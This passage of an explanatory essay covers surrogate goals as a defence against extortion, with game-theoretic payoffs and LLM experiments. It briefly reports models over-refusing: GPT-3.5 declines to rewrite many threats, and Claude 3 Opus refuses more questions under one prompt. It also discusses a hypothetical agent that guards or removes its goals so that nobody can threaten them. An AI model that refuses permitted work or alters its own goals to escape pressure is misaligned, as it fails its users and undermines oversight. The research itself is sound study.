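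The last prompt in the third and fourth methods does not mention surrogate goals. If the prompt revealed that the threat was harmless to the user, the model might be less likely to give in, and the surrogate goal would stop working.

The researchers sampled each model 20 times per scenario and compared how often it gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary threat. Fine-tuning brought the two rates closest together, and the three-step method came a close second. The simple prompt did much worse with every model. The three-step method worked badly with GPT-3.5, however, because the model refused to rewrite so many of the threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios had usable answers.

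The test for side effects used 1,216 other scenarios in which the model could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat. The three-step method changed the models' answers by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points. The simple prompt changed them by slightly more than 5 points when the models could reason step by step and by more than 10 when they could not. The simple prompt also lowered some models' scores on standard tests of ability. Claude 3 Opus, for example, did much worse, apparently because it refused to answer more questions. The other methods had little or no effect on these scores.

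The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current systems may follow a simple prompt much better. The instructions also partly shaped the models' ordinary behaviour. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, and others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones, so the researchers wrote prompts to make them distinguish better between the two.

The experiment had no actual threatener. It tested whether an agent can respond to both threats in the same way, which Alice would need to believe before she switched, but not whether she would believe it or switch. The models could also only give in or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a real target might respond to a threat of negative advertising by preparing its own advertisements, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to a threat of burning money would be.

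### Threateners who ignore the surrogate

Some threateners will still threaten the animals. They may not have heard of the surrogate, or may find Bob's agent hard to inspect. Alice might also want to frighten other people who care about animals but have no surrogate, and burning money would not frighten them. Or she might threaten both to harm the animals and to burn money, to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests a surrogate without an upper limit, so that Alice can increase the pressure by threatening to burn more money instead of adding cruelty.

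A surrogate goal also doesn't prevent harm that people do for reasons unrelated to threats. For example, someone who eats meat because he likes it will not switch to burning money.

These exceptions matter more when the threats are worse. If everyone switched, carrying out threats would waste resources but do no harm. In the earlier calculation, using 1% of resources to carry out threats cancelled the entire value of the future when each unit did 99 units of harm. With a surrogate that everyone accepted, the loss would be 1%. If a tenth of those resources still went into real harm, the loss would be about 11%.

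### Bob's reason to become tougher

The surrogate changes Bob's incentives even if it doesn't change Alice's. Without it, Bob gets −4 if his agent refuses a threat and 2 if it gives in, so he prefers that it give in. With the surrogate, he gets 5 if his agent refuses, so he wants it to refuse every time, even if refusing does nothing to discourage threats.

If Alice expects him to act on this, the surrogate fails, because she would get 4 by threatening to burn a unit and could still hope for 10 by threatening the animals. Bob therefore has to promise not only that his agent will treat the two threats alike, but also that it will treat both as it would have treated a threat against the animals if surrogate goals did not exist. That is hard to prove, because nobody can observe how tough he would have been without surrogate goals.

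He might break the promise without noticing. Suppose many people have agents with surrogate goals, and a share *s* of threateners target the surrogates. An agent that always refuses leaves its owner with an average of 5*s* − 4(1 − *s*) per threat, compared with 2 for one that always gives in, so refusing does better once *s* is above two-thirds. If people copy whoever has done well, more agents will refuse without anyone planning it, and threateners will have a reason to go back to threatening animals.

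This problem is smaller in an isolated negotiation. Bob could hire the lawyer he normally uses and pay her according to the agent's payoffs in the table, so that a burnt unit would reduce her fee as much as cruelty would. She would have no reason to refuse more often than before, even if he asked her to. But he could still choose a more aggressive lawyer. An AI system that permanently adopted the surrogate goal would also have no reason to become tougher for Bob's sake, as long as Bob could no longer adjust it.

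Yudkowsky raised a related objection. An agent that really cares about platinum spheres has the same reason to protect them that it once had to protect its life. It might add a second surrogate to protect the first, or remove the first so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann replies that the agent could commit to keeping its new goals, though he admits it is unclear how. He also thinks that an agent that follows updateless decision theory, which chooses the best overall policy instead of the best act at each moment, would not need to change its goals. It could respond to threats against the surrogate as if it cared about the surrogate.

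### Whether safer threats would be more common

People who would never mistreat an animal might be willing to threaten to burn money. The law may also forbid cruelty but not burning one's own property. A surrogate could therefore increase the number of threats even if Alice herself would have to give up exactly as much to threaten the surrogate as to threaten the animals.

If Bob refuses a threat, he ends up 10 units short of the fair deal when Alice responds with cruelty, but only 1 unit short when she burns a unit instead. Giving in leaves him 4 units short either way. The table shows by what factor the number of threats he receives could grow before the surrogate left him worse off.

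| Harm from cruelty | Agent gives in half of the time | Agent gives in 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 9 units | 2.8 times as many | 1.2 times as many |
| 99 units | 21 times as many | 3.7 times as many |

A surrogate goal is most valuable to people who often refuse to give in to threats or who face catastrophic ones. Someone who nearly always gives in to moderate threats has little to gain from a surrogate goal, and adopting one would be a mistake if it led to even slightly more threats.

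### Which improvement to adopt

Several safe improvements may be available, and the parties may rank them differently. In the game of Chicken with the option to concede, the drivers could add 2 to all of the first driver's payoffs and leave the second's unchanged, or do the reverse. Both changes are safe, since neither driver ends up worse off and the incentives to dare or swerve stay the same. Each driver will prefer the change that gives them the extra 2. If they cannot agree, they return to the original game, where they risk a crash that gives each of them −9.

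Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *SPI (safe Pareto improvement) selection problem*. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that allowing payments tends to make it harder, because payments give the parties more ways to shift gains between them. The guarantee that DiGiovanni and colleagues prove partly solves the problem, since it establishes how far the parties can safely go but leaves the rest unsettled.

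Bob's surrogate goal leaves less to argue about because Alice gets 4 from a failed threat whether she is cruel or burns a unit, so the whole improvement goes to Bob. She might still ask for a share. If he paid her 1 unit to threaten only the surrogate, he would end with 4 instead of −4 after a failed threat, but he would be paying her to agree not to be cruel, which is another form of extortion.

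### Why extortion continues

Alice still gets 10 when Bob's agent gives in, and Bob still gets 2. The surrogate goal cannot change this and still work, because Alice accepts it only if threatening it gains her as much as threatening the animals. Baumann acknowledges that a surrogate goal does not prevent the loss of resources or stop a malicious party from growing more powerful by extortion.

Baumann suggests combining surrogate goals with other defences, such as refusing to give in. A threatener might punish Bob for announcing that he will refuse, so Baumann thinks it may help to adopt the surrogate goal first, in the hope that any punishment will target the surrogate. But Bob would have to refuse threats against the animals as firmly as threats against the surrogate. If his agent refused only threats to burn money, Alice would go back to threatening cruelty.
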